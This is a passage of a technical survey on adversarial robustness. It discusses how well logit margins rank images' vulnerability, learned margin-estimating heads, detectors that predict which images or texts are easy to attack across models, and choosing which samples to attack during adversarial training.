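This loss falls most steeply at small R, so training gives the most weight to the most vulnerable images. Xu and colleagues rejected the logit margin as a stand-in for the input margin, arguing that a larger logit margin does not necessarily mean a larger input margin. Results on most of the 32 models suggest that they were too pessimistic, but their objection holds for their own model.

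Architecture seems unlikely to explain XU80's low tau, because CU80 and four other CIFAR-10 models in the study share that architecture and all have a tau of at least 0.73. Synthetic training data seems an unlikely cause too, because CU80 trained on 20 million synthetic images and XU80 on only 10 million. Bad margin labels could lower tau on both exceptions, but the labels are not mere noise, because a head trained on the same features ranks both models' inputs much better than the logit margin does.

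Still, only two models show this pattern, and the trait they share has not been tested as the cause. DI02, one of the ten l2 models, is a partial counterexample. It appears to be the l2 version of Ding and colleagues' model. It has the lowest tau of the ten, which fits the pattern, but that tau is 0.66, close to the others, and its AUROC is 0.959. The training method therefore does not automatically produce the problem seen in DI0. A direct test would be to train one architecture on one dataset with both kinds of objective and compare the taus.

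### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

Smoothness might seem to imply margin consistency. A network is *L-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The decision flips only when the logit margin falls to zero, and a network with a small L can't lose a large margin over a short distance.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a sharp form of this argument. If the logit vector moves by an l2 distance D, the difference between two of its entries changes by at most √2·D. A flip therefore requires a logit margin of at most √2·D, and in an L-Lipschitz network D is at most L times the size of the change to the input. Hence

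d_in(x) ≥ d_out(x) / (√2·L)

The inequality runs one way. A large logit margin implies a large input margin, but a small logit margin implies nothing, because the true input margin can be far above the bound. Suppose √2·L is 100 and consider two pictures:

| Picture | Logit margin | Guaranteed input margin | True input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2.0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| U | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.050 |

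Both guarantees are correct, but the logit margin ranks the more vulnerable picture as safer. Ngnawé and colleagues give the general form of this counterexample and conclude that neither smoothness nor robustness implies margin consistency.

A lower bound on the margin is enough for training. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) enlarges the margin in feature space while controlling the Lipschitz constant, because raising the lower bound guarantees a larger input margin. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for the logit margin. A lower bound is not enough for ranking, since U's true margin could lie anywhere above 0.015.

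What is missing is a floor. Move from an input straight to its nearest boundary point, and the logit margin falls from d_out to zero over a distance d_in. Call the average rate of fall s, so that

d_out(x) = s(x) · d_in(x)

The rate s is 100 for T and 30 for U. A Lipschitz bound limits how large s can be, but not how small. If s stayed between s_min and s_max for every input, the logit margin would correctly order any two inputs whose input margins differ by more than a factor of s_max/s_min. Here that factor is about 3.3 and the input margins differ by a factor of only 2.5, so the logit margin can order T and U incorrectly.

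This suggests one explanation for the exceptions. When every training image faces the same ε, the loss rewards a logit gap that persists over the same distance around every image, which might keep s fairly even. A method that trains at each image's own boundary point is less likely to do so. Ding and colleagues found that training on boundary points alone left the logit gap very flat around the images, so they added a loss on unaltered images to make it steeper. DI0's accuracy of 84.36% matches a model trained with that added loss, so we can't assume that DI0 is equally flat. The explanation can easily be checked by using the input and logit margins that go into tau to calculate s for every test image, then comparing whether s varies more in DI0 and XU80 than in the other models.

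### The local isometry hypothesis

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the map h from pixels to features behaves locally like an *isometry*, a map that preserves distances, up to a scale factor κ:

‖x − x′‖ = κ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

The nearest boundary point in pixels would then correspond to the nearest one in feature space, and d_in would equal κ·d_feat. With equidistant weights, the logit margin would be proportional to both. This requires κ to be the same for all inputs, since otherwise two inputs equally far from the boundary in feature space could have very different input margins.

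No such map can preserve every distance here. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and a standard ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so h must flatten many directions completely. The hypothesis allows for this because it requires h to preserve distances only in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary.

For each image x, Ngnawé and colleagues measured the distance between its features and those of x′, the altered image that the attack produced. This distance correlates with both the input margin and the logit margin.

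A little algebra shows which step carries more weight. If classes i and j tie at x′, then

f_i(x) − f_j(x) = (w_i − w_j)·(h(x) − h(x′))

The right side is the length of the weight difference times the feature distance times the cosine of the angle between the weight and feature differences. The second correlation therefore only requires that the angle and the length of the weight difference don't vary too much between images. The first correlation is more substantial because it concerns how much the network stretches pixel changes when it maps them to features.

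Correlation is much weaker than isometry, though. The measurements support the claim that the stretch is even enough to preserve most of the order. This describes how margin consistency comes about but doesn't explain why adversarial training would produce it.

### Neural collapse

Too much training could eventually erase the information in the logit margin. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes *neural collapse*, which occurs when training continues after the model classifies every training image correctly. The features of each class shrink towards their average. These averages spread out to equal distances from one another, and the weight vectors line up with them.

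Equidistant weights make the logit margin proportional to d_feat. But if all images in a class had identical features, they would all have the same logit margin, however far each was from the boundary in pixels. The logit margin would then convert perfectly to feature distance, but it couldn't be used to rank images within the class.

*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) finds that adversarial training does not prevent collapse, which occurs for both unaltered and attacked training images. The 2020 paper reports that robustness improves as collapse progresses, but input margins can grow on average while the features lose information about which images have the larger ones.

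Ngnawé and colleagues reply that real networks never collapse completely, and that an image's remaining deviation from its class average holds the information about its distance to the boundary. The high taus in their study support this for normally trained models. However, those taus come from test images, whereas the descriptions of collapse concern training images, which training can pull together directly. A direct test, which no one seems to have published, would be to continue training one model well past zero training error and measure tau along the way.

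### Later work

The 2024 study is still the main evidence. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in it has a robust accuracy of 67.73%, but RobustBench lists a model at 73.71%, so the logit margins of the strongest models still need testing.

The closest follow-up is *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, which applies the idea to 143 microscope slides of lung tumours. It computes one logit margin per slide and gives slides with small margins more weight in training. It reports Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. These aren't comparable to the figures above because they measure alignment between feature space and the logits, both of which lie on the output side of the network. The paper has no input margins from an attack, so its correlations can't establish whether small logit margins identify the vulnerable slides.

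The same paper treats neural collapse as a threat and adds a contrastive loss to counter it. This remedy is odd because a contrastive loss pulls features of the same class together, and the paper reports overly tight clusters as a result. The method then needs a third loss to restore variation within each class.

*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a version of the logit margin as a common score for deciding which images to attack during training. This version subtracts the highest rival logit from the logit of the correct class, so it needs a label and is negative when the model is wrong. A misclassified image with a large input margin therefore gets a very low score.

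## Training a head to estimate the margin from features

The logit margin ranks images poorly on DI0 and XU80, the two CIFAR-10 models whose training directly enlarges input margins. For each, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a head that takes the model's features and outputs a *pseudo-margin*, a number meant to rank images in the same order as their input margins. They took the design from a 2019 head that predicts a classifier's errors.

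Checking whether a model needs such a head takes little compute. One can attack a few hundred test images and compute tau between their input margins and logit margins. Ngnawé and colleagues found that this estimate changes little with the number of images, and a few hundred are plenty to tell a tau of 0.3 from one of 0.75.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier, so that its weights no longer change.
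2. Draw 5,000 images at random from the classifier's training set and set 1,000 of them aside for validation.
3. Measure the input margin of each image with the FAB attack.
4. Run each image through the classifier once and store its features.
5. Pass the features through five dense layers of 512 units with ReLU activations. (In a dense layer, every unit receives every output of the layer before.) A final unit applies a sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
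6. Adjust the head's weights to minimise the mean squared error over the other 4,000 images:

loss = (1/4,000) Σ (g(h(x)) − d_in(x))²

Here h(x) is the feature vector, g is the head and d_in(x) is the margin that the attack measured. After training, estimating the margin of a new image takes one pass through the classifier and one through the head, with no attack.

The classifier stays frozen while the head trains because each margin depends on the classifier's weights. If training the head also changed those weights, the decision boundary would move and the measured margins would no longer be accurate.

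XU80's architecture produces 640 features, so the head has about 1.4 million weights, or roughly 345 for each of its 4,000 training images. A head this size could memorise the training margins, so the validation images are used to check for this. Running the head takes about 1.4 million multiplications, compared with about five billion for the classifier.

To measure the input margin in step 3, one has to give the attack the class that the model predicts. Many attacks instead look for a change that moves the prediction away from the correct label, which is how Scionis and colleagues define the search. If the model already misclassifies an image, no change is necessary and the margin comes out as zero. A head trained on such margins would partly learn to predict the model's errors.

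### Why squared error can produce a ranking

The loss never compares two images, even though only the order of the pseudo-margins matters. Ngnawé and colleagues describe this as a *pointwise* approach to ranking, in which the head estimates each margin separately and the images are then ordered by those estimates. It works because the head can reverse two images with very different margins only if it makes a large error on at least one of them. If the margins differ by 4/255, for example, that error must be at least 2/255.

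A head can have a low squared error and still misorder images whose margins are close. Suppose four images have margins of 2, 4, 6 and 30 brightness steps. A head that outputs 4.1, 4.0, 3.9 and 30 has a total squared error of only 8.82 but reverses three of the six pairs. A head that outputs 2, 4, 6 and 20 reverses none, so it has a higher tau, even though its total squared error is 100.

A head trained to minimize squared error can also rank images wrongly, because its best output for images with the same features is their average margin. Suppose all images of type M have a margin of 0.035, while 60% of type N images have a margin of 0.01 and 40% have a margin of 0.08. If the features don't distinguish the two groups within N, the head outputs 0.035 for M and 0.038 for N, so it ranks N as safer. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, or about 0.031, 60% of N images are vulnerable and no M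 images are.

A *pairwise* loss compares images directly. If the first of two images has the smaller margin, a common choice is

loss = log(1 + exp(g₁ − g₂))

where g₁ and g₂ are the head's outputs for the two images. The loss is small when g₂ is well above g₁ and grows when the order is reversed. In the example it would push M's score above N's, because the M image has the larger margin in 60% of mixed pairs.

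The pairwise loss depends only on differences between outputs, so the outputs no longer estimate a distance in pixel values. It is also sensitive to errors in the measured margins. The 4,000 images form about 8 million pairs, and in many of them the margins are so close that an attack's overshoot could reverse the order. One could leave those pairs out. Ngnawé and colleagues trained only with squared error, so it is unclear whether a pairwise loss would have given a better ranking.

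### The sigmoid and the scale of the target

A sigmoid outputs values between 0 and 1. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, l-infinity margins also lie in this range, so the head can in principle match them without rescaling. But the margins cluster near 0. To output 8/255, the last unit needs an input of about −3.4, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.03 instead of its maximum of 0.25. Gradients passing back through the sigmoid are therefore about eight times smaller than they would be in the middle of the range.

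The loss also becomes hard to interpret. Take two images with margins of 4/255 and 12/255. An untrained head outputs about 0.5 for both, which gives a mean squared error of 0.22. If it then learns to output 8/255 for every image, the error falls by 99.9%, to 0.00025, even though the output doesn't show which image has the larger margin.

Dividing all margins by 0.1 before training would move these two targets to about 0.16 and 0.47. The error of the constant answer would be 100 times larger, so separating the images would reduce the error by much more. Optimisers that adjust their step size to the size of the gradients would reduce the problem even without rescaling. Ngnawé and colleagues report no rescaling, and their heads clearly learned to rank. But repeating the procedure in l2 will require rescaling, because l2 margins can exceed 1, as many did in the tests of Paiton and colleagues.

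Rescaling need not be linear. In *Smoothing the Black-Box*, Jiménez and Pujol (2026) trained models to copy a two-class classifier by regression on the distance to its boundary, raised to a power α. With α = 0.5, margins of 4/255 and 12/255 become 0.125 and 0.217, which are about three times as far apart. The square root keeps the measured margins in order but gives the largest ones less weight. It also corrects the problem in the example above, where the average target becomes 0.187 for M and 0.173 for N.

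The choice of the power α mattered in Jiménez and Pujol's experiments. With α = 1, neural-network copies disagreed with the original classifier 4% to 8% more often than copies trained on its labels alone. With the best α in each case, they disagreed 2% to 4% less often. Jiménez and Pujol picked the best α after seeing the results, which inflates the improvement, and they measured agreement on labels instead of ranking. Still, trying several powers for a margin head and comparing tau on the validation images would take little compute.

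Raina and Gales avoided the question of scale by training a head with one hidden layer on a yes-or-no target, but such a target provides no information about the order of images on the same side of the threshold.

### Results on the two models

The head ranks images much better than the logit margin does on both models. The table also includes the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, which corrects for unequal distances between the weight vectors. Vulnerability is again measured at 8/255.

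| Model | Score | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 64.0% | 0.675 | 0.709 | 82.6% |
| DI0 | Exact feature distance | 0.32 | 66.0% | 0.708 | 0.743 | 80.6% |
| DI0 | Trained head | 0.57 | 78.5% | 0.885 | 0.890 | 51.1% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 71.5% | 0.833 | 0.805 | 83.4% |
| XU80 | Exact feature distance | 0.45 | 72.5% | 0.843 | 0.823 | 82.4% |
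| XU80 | Trained head | 0.62 | 81.0% | 0.937 | 0.902 | 33.0% |

The head puts about 40% fewer pairs in the wrong order than the logit margin does on DI0, and a third fewer on XU80. The exact feature distance achieves only a small part of that gain, so unequal weight vectors can't be the main reason the logit margin fails.

A random score's expected AUPR equals the fraction of test images that are vulnerable, which is 43% to 59% on DI0 and 30% to 36% on XU80. The AUPRs are similar on both, so the result on XU80 is a larger improvement over chance.

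XU80's logit margin has a respectable AUROC but a very high false positive rate at 95% detection. Together, these figures imply that it detects about 80% of vulnerable images on average at false positive rates below 83%. The remaining fifth are harder to detect because some have logit margins as large as those of very robust images. The head evidently detects many of these, since it reaches 95% detection with far fewer false positives.

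Even so, neither head makes its model as easy to rank as an ordinary adversarially trained one. On the other 30 models in the study, the untrained logit margin puts 84% to 92% of pairs in the right order. For detection, the lowest AUROC among those models is 0.930 and the highest false positive rate is 32.8%. XU80's head comes close to these values, but DI0's does not. DI0's head may have less information to use because its network is narrower, with only 256 features, but two models are too few to tell.

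### What the head's success says about the features

The logit margin and the pseudo-margin are computed from the same feature vector, so the features must contain information about the input margin that is missing from the logit margin. That information may concern s, the average rate at which the logit margin falls on the way to the boundary. A head can correct for differences in s between images if it can estimate s from the features.

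A modest network can learn from 4,000 examples how to estimate the margin from the features, and its estimates are useful on test images. This is a stronger finding than that the features hold the information. An image and a model together determine the input margin, so any features that differ from image to image contain the margin in principle, even if only an extremely complicated rule could extract it.

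That rule might be crude. Ngnawé and colleagues report that input margins differ systematically between classes, and that the logit margin's tau also varies considerably between classes on a weakly margin-consistent model. Suppose s is typically 100 for cats and 30 for ships. A logit margin of 1.5 then means an input margin of 0.015 for a cat and 0.05 for a ship. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of image pairs combine two classes. A head could therefore raise tau a good deal just by recognising the class and putting all classes on a common scale, without learning anything about individual images.

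### Controls that would narrow the explanation

A simple test of this would be to replace each margin in the training set with that of another random image of the same class. This shuffling preserves the average margin of each class but breaks every other link between features and margins. If the retrained head still reached a tau near 0.57 on DI0, class alone would explain the result. Shuffling the margins across all classes is less informative, because tau on the test images should then be about zero, and any other value would point to a fault in the experiment, such as test images in the training set.

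A *linear head* would test how simple the rule is. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, so for XU80 it has 641 adjustable numbers instead of 1.4 million. It can't compute the logit margin, which compares different pairs of classes for different images, so a fair test would add the logit margin to its inputs. If this version matched the five-layer head, the missing information would lie along a single direction in feature space.

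One could also train heads on earlier layers, or on features from a completely different network. If an earlier layer gave a better ranking, the classifier would have discarded some of the information by the last layer, or at least made it harder to extract. If the other network's features worked equally well, the head would mostly be learning which pictures are easy to attack in general, and the result would be little evidence of how DI0 or XU80 represents them.

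Ngnawé and colleagues trained the head on 5,000 images from the classifier's own training set. The methods behind DI0 and XU80 work by enlarging the margins of images in that set, so the relation between features and margins may be different for images that the classifier has never seen. Training the head on held-out images, such as half of the 10,000 test images, and testing it on the other half would remove this mismatch and might well improve the published figures.

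Ngnawé and colleagues report none of these controls. They also give a single result for each model, so we don't know how much tau would change with another random sample of 5,000 images. They don't vary the number of images either. If tau is still rising at 4,000 images, a head trained on more would score above 0.57 and 0.62.

They did not train a head on any of the 30 models where the logit margin works well, which may be the simplest and most revealing experiment missing. If a head raised CU80's tau from 0.73 to 0.85, the trained heads on DI0 and XU80 would still be far behind, and those models' features would probably contain less information about margins than CU80's. If CU80's tau stayed at 0.73, the features of all three models would look more alike, and the main difference would be how well the logit margin uses them.

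The evidence is also limited to two WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and to l-infinity margins from one attack. It is unknown whether a head would help on larger images, with l2 margins, or on a vision transformer with a weak logit margin.

### Learned distance estimates since 2024

No one seems to have repeated the pseudo-margin experiment, but work from 2025 and 2026 bears on some of the gaps. The most relevant is *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026), which predicts a different kind of margin. It builds on *randomized smoothing*, where a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and the most common label becomes the prediction. That label's share of the copies determines an l2 radius around the image within which the prediction cannot change. The radius applies to this smoothed prediction, and the classifier's own input margin can be smaller.

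Counting votes takes thousands of forward passes per image. Park and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered image in a single pass. In their main version, they copied the classifier and retrained only its head, which is normally one linear layer in networks of this kind. The training targets were the classifier's votes on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image, which is far more labelling work than attacking 5,000 images.

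They also retrained the whole copy and trained the same architecture from scratch, which shows how much the fixed features contribute. The table gives how much they had to lower the predicted winning share to keep it at or below the true share for about three in four images, so smaller values are better.

| Dataset | Head only | Whole network, starting from the classifier | Whole network, from scratch |
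|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining only the head worked almost as well as retraining everything, and much better than training from scratch. The features that a network learns for classification seem to contain most of what a radius predictor needs, in an easily extracted form. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, keeping the features fixed worked less well than retraining everything. A margin head for those datasets might similarly do better if one fine-tuned a separate copy of the whole classifier, leaving the original frozen so that its margins stayed the same.

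These corrections are an imperfect measure because they only count overestimates, so a network that always underestimated the margin would need none. The paper's main score, certified accuracy, doesn't help here because on CIFAR-100 it stays at 33.91% even when the correction rises to 0.76. A share lowered by 0.76 can't exceed one half, so by the paper's own definition no image should count as certified. Park and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, so their results can't be compared with the taus of 0.57 and 0.62.

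Jiménez and Pujol trained models to predict distances directly from the inputs, without a classifier's features, using up to a million artificial points. The average error was 0.01 to 0.04 on problems with two input numbers, 0.08 to 0.15 with seven, about 0.29 with 30 and 0.44 to 0.50 with 60. The error probably grows partly because distances themselves grow with the number of inputs. The reference distances are also less reliable with more inputs, because they came from a random search for points with the opposite label. Even so, the trend is discouraging for predicting margins from raw pixels, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers.

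A trained head should also be compared with margin estimates that need no training. *RAT* (2025) describes two, both intended for detecting misclassified images. The slower one doubles the size of a one-step FGSM attack until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval to find where the change occurs. The faster one computes a single attack direction and uses the slope of the model's outputs along it to estimate the distance at which another class would score highest.

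The fast estimate is slower than a head because it needs gradients for every new image, but it requires no attacked training set. It also measures the local slope of the outputs directly, and variation in that slope is the suspected reason the logit margin fails on DI0 and XU80. If the fast estimate ranked their images as well as the trained heads do, there would be little reason to attack 5,000 images to train a head, except where the extra time per image matters.

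## Predicting which inputs are easy to attack on an unseen model

The heads in the previous section estimate margins for the same model that produced their features. Raina and Gales instead trained a detector on the features of three image classifiers and used it to predict which images would be easy to attack on a fourth. The detector gets no information about the fourth model, so it can succeed only if the same images tend to be vulnerable on different models.

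### How the detector works

People differ on how large a change has to be before they notice it, so Raina and Gales use two thresholds instead of a single ε. An image is *attackable* on a model if its input margin is below a small threshold, *robust* if the margin is above a larger one, and neither if it falls in between. For margins measured with the one-step attack FGSM, they set the thresholds at 0.05 and 0.39. The second is very large, since it allows every pixel value to change by about 99 of the 255 brightness steps. An image is *universally attackable* if it is attackable on every model in a set, and *universally robust* if it is robust on every model in the set.

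Each of the three seen models gets its own head, with one hidden layer:

D(h) = σ(W₁ σ(W₀ h))

Here h is the model's feature vector, W₀ and W₁ are the trained weights and σ is the sigmoid. The output is the probability that the image is attackable on that model. A second set of heads does the same for robust images. To score a new image, the detector runs all three seen models, averages the outputs of their heads and raises the average to a power:

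P(universally attackable) ≈ [(D₁ + D₂ + D₃)/3]^α, with α ≥ 1

The exponent α accounts for an image being less likely to be attackable on every model than on one. If α is 2, an average of 0.8 becomes 0.64. But raising scores to a power never changes their order, and Raina and Gales report results at the best threshold, so α doesn't affect those results. It would matter only to someone using the output as a probability.

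The average doesn't quite match the definition. If the heads output 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for one image and 0.6 three times for another, the first image gets the higher average (0.63 versus 0.6), even though it is probably not attackable on the third model. Multiplying the outputs would give 0.08 and 0.22 and rank the second image higher. Raina and Gales tried the product and found it slightly worse, perhaps because a single inaccurate head can distort it.

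### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The seen models were a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, and the held-out model was a wide ResNet. None was adversarially trained. Raina and Gales set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, measured each image's FGSM margin on the seen models, and trained the heads on these measurements. They tested the detector on the 10,000 test images.

Two baselines for comparison use the maximum class probability, on the assumption that low-confidence images are easy to attack. One uses the unseen model's own confidence, and the other averages the confidence of the three seen models.

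The results are *F1 scores*. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is *recall*, the share of positives that the detector catches. These are the scores with FGSM labels:

| Images to find | Dataset | Held-out model's confidence | Seen models' confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the held-out model | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
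| Universally attackable | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Universally robust | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Attackable on the held-out model only | CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The held-out model's own confidence is slightly better than the detector at identifying which images can be attacked on that model for CIFAR-10, but the detector is better for CIFAR-100. Compared with the model's confidence, the detector does best at identifying universally robust CIFAR-100 images. Its score of 0.565 looks low beside its other results, but the held-out model's confidence scores only 0.026.

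### Why F1 depends on the share of positives

Suppose a share p of the images are positives and a detector simply flags everything. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, so

F1 = 2p/(1 + p)

Labeling every image positive gives an F1 of 0.82 if 70% of images are positives, so an F1 of 0.8 can be worthless. If only 1% are positives, the same strategy gives 0.02, and an F1 of 0.5 would be a large improvement.

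The scores in the table also put an upper limit on p. Each is the best F1 over all thresholds, including the one that flags everything, so p can be at most F1/(2 − F1). The lowest score in each row gives the tightest limit.

For universally robust CIFAR-100 images, the lowest score is 0.026, so at most 1.3% of the test images, or about 130, are positives. With 130 positives, a detector with no access to the target model could reach an F1 of 0.565 by flagging 130 images, 73 of them correctly.

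The results for attackable images are much less impressive. Up to 73% of the CIFAR-100 images could be attackable on the held-out model, in which case flagging every image would score 0.845 and the detector only 0.03 more. On CIFAR-10, the detector might beat flagging every image by just 0.002. On the full precision-recall curves for universally attackable images, the detector does modestly better over a wide range of thresholds. An AUROC would have made these results easier to judge.

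### Images vulnerable only on the new model

No method finds the images that are attackable only on the held-out model. These images make up at most 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.9% of the CIFAR-100 test set. On CIFAR-100, all three methods score exactly 0.018, as they would if they could do no better than flag every image.

More training data wouldn't solve this. By definition, these images are not attackable on any of the seen models, so the more accurate the three heads are, the lower they score them. The held-out model's confidence may be low for these images, but it is also low for thousands of images that are attackable on every model. One could look for images with both low confidence on the held-out model and a low detector score, but Raina and Gales did not test this.

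### Testing with a stronger attack

Raina and Gales also tested the FGSM-trained detector on margins measured with eight steps of PGD, lowering the thresholds to 0.03 and 0.10. The detector still works, as expected given that the two attacks rank images similarly. For universally attackable images, it scores 0.777 on CIFAR-10 and 0.893 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.636 and 0.846 for the held-out model's confidence.

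Most of the CIFAR-10 gain is possible without a trained head, since averaging the seen models' confidence already reaches 0.754. Other models' confidence predicts this target better than the attacked model's own, which makes sense because the task is to find images that are attackable on all four models.

For universally robust CIFAR-100 images, the detector's F1 score falls from 0.565 under FGSM to 0.233 under PGD. This may be because the detector partly learned where FGSM fails. But the drop alone doesn't show this, because at most about 25 test images are universally robust under PGD, and F1 tends to fall when positives become rarer, even if the detector ranks images just as well.

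### Estimates that need no trained head

If vulnerability depends partly on the image itself, it might be predictable without a classifier. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) predicts it from the amount of texture in a photograph's main object. The method marks the object, applies a standard edge filter and averages the absolute response over the whole image, counting everything outside the object as zero. Images with small or faint objects get low scores and should be easy to attack.

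Liang and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs this way, created altered versions using one model and tried them on eight others. Attacks on the lowest-scoring 10% succeeded 13.39 percentage points more often than attacks on random images. The difference was 12.24 points on six adversarially trained models, so the pattern does not depend on fragile models. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with attacks, though, because they count an attack as successful whenever the final label is wrong, even if the model already misclassified the original image, and small, faint objects are harder to classify even without an attack.

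With access to the attacked model's gradients, one can do much better. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, studied attacks that make an object detector miss a pedestrian. They estimate the distance to failure as

2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

where g is the gap between the log of the detection score and the log of its threshold, b is the gap's slope in the steepest direction and κ is its curvature in that direction. The formula also works for a logit gap. In the one-pixel example used earlier to explain FAB, g is 0.75, b is 2 and κ is −8, which gives the true margin of 0.25. The straight-line estimate was 0.375.

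On two datasets, this estimate had Spearman correlations of 0.975 and 0.922 with the number of steps PGD needed. The steps have a fixed size, so the count is roughly a distance. For a second attack, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. The experiments used a single detector architecture and the attacked model's own gradients, so they don't test transfer. They suggest that a trained head is most useful where gradients are unavailable or too slow to compute.

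### Choosing which images to attack in training

Adversarial training is expensive because it attacks every training image repeatedly. If only some images are worth attacking, a vulnerability score could identify them.

Raina and Gales tested this by training their wide ResNet further on adversarial examples made from part of the 10,000 images they had set aside. They compared choosing the images at random, by the model's uncertainty and by the detector's score. Using the detector's score gave the most robust model at every fraction they tried, and attacking 40% of the images gave competitive robustness. However, they had trained the detector on these same images, which required measuring FGSM margins for all of them on three models. The experiment supports attacking the more vulnerable images, but it doesn't show that the detector can find them in new data or that the whole procedure saves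 much computation.

Attacking only part of the training data may be enough to make a model robust, even without a precise vulnerability score. In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) chose a subset of the data before training and attacked only that subset. When they attacked only CIFAR-10's cats, the model's robust accuracy on the other nine classes rose from practically zero to 37.8%. Attacking only cars gave 17.1%. Attacking half of the images recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class part of ImageNet. Images that were harder for the model to classify tended to be more useful to attack, but this advantage shrank on more complex datasets.

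Two later studies disagree on whether small logit margins identify the right images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch, favouring images whose logit margin is close to zero. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* tests this method against its own, AGAT. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255:

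| Images attacked in training | Ye and colleagues, 25% attacked | AGAT experiments, 20% attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.55% | 0.00% |
| All | 38.02% | 36.09% |
| Random selection | 30.23% | 31.95% |
| Small logit margins | 40.25% | 31.92% |
| AGAT's selection | – | 38.49% |

Choosing by logit margin gains ten points in the first study but nothing in the second. The second seems more reliable because it averages three runs and its ordinary model has no robust accuracy, as one would expect. The 11.55% robust accuracy that Ye and colleagues report for an ordinary model suggests their test attack was too weak. In the AGAT experiments, choosing by logit margin was 3 to 5 points better than random choice on CIFAR-100 but 2 to 3 points worse on Tiny ImageNet, so it has no consistent advantage.

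AGAT selects images by slope instead of margin. It flips, crops or partly erases a copy of each image, then divides the change in the logits by the change in the pixels. This ratio is related to s, the rate at which the logit margin falls on the way to the boundary. But these alterations are usually far larger than 8/255, so the ratio may not describe how the logits change within the ε-ball.

It is also surprising that attacking fewer images would beat attacking all of them. The fully trained model in the AGAT experiments is only 73.87% accurate, while a ResNet-18 that Ngnawé and colleagues trained in the standard way is 81.85% accurate, with a robust accuracy of 36.91% under the stronger AutoAttack. AGAT may therefore look better than it should because the baseline was poorly trained.

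Ye and colleagues cut training time from 256 to 199 minutes, which is 22% and well short of the "nearly 2×" they describe. AGAT cuts it by 14% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100.

### Text classifiers

Text has no pixel values to change slightly, so a margin needs a different definition. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, build one in two steps. An attack's own rules determine which edits it may make, such as replacing words with synonyms but leaving common words like "the" alone. A separate measure determines how far an edited text is from the original, typically

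distance = 1 − h·h′

where h and h′ are vectors of length 1 that a language model computes to represent the meaning of the two texts. The margin is the smallest distance among the permitted edits that change the classifier's decision.

They trained heads on the features of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa and held out a fourth language model, Electra. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and tweets by emotion. They used TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, to label texts as attackable (threshold 0.15) or robust (threshold 0.35).

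The detector did well when it was trained and tested on the same attack. For texts attackable on Electra, it scored an F1 of 0.461 on reviews and 0.516 on tweets, compared with 0.244 and 0.457 for Electra's own confidence. Using confidence may be no better than flagging every text. As with images, no method could find the few texts attackable only on the held-out model.

The detector failed to find attackable texts under a different attack, BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words. All three methods scored 0.555 on universally attackable reviews and 0.582 or 0.583 on tweets. These nearly identical scores suggest that the best threshold again flagged every text. The detector did better on universally robust reviews, scoring 0.250 against 0.129 for the next best method.

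TextFooler and BAE barely agree on which texts are easy to attack. Their Spearman correlations were between 0.03 and 0.17, compared with 0.82 or more between FGSM and the other image attacks. Raina and Gales convincingly attribute this to the attacks' different rules. Image attacks all search for the same smallest change and differ only in how close they get to it. Each text attack permits different edits, so two attacks would find different margins for the same text even if both searched perfectly.

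The same study ran four attacks, each with its default limits, on the reviews. Each attack fooled the models on 61% to 85% of the reviews they had classified correctly, but for 96% to 98% of those reviews, at least one of the four succeeded. A text that looks safe to a detector trained on one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to the others.

### Whether margins matter when every input is vulnerable

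The image classifiers in the attackability study had only ordinary training, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that margins are very informative for such models.

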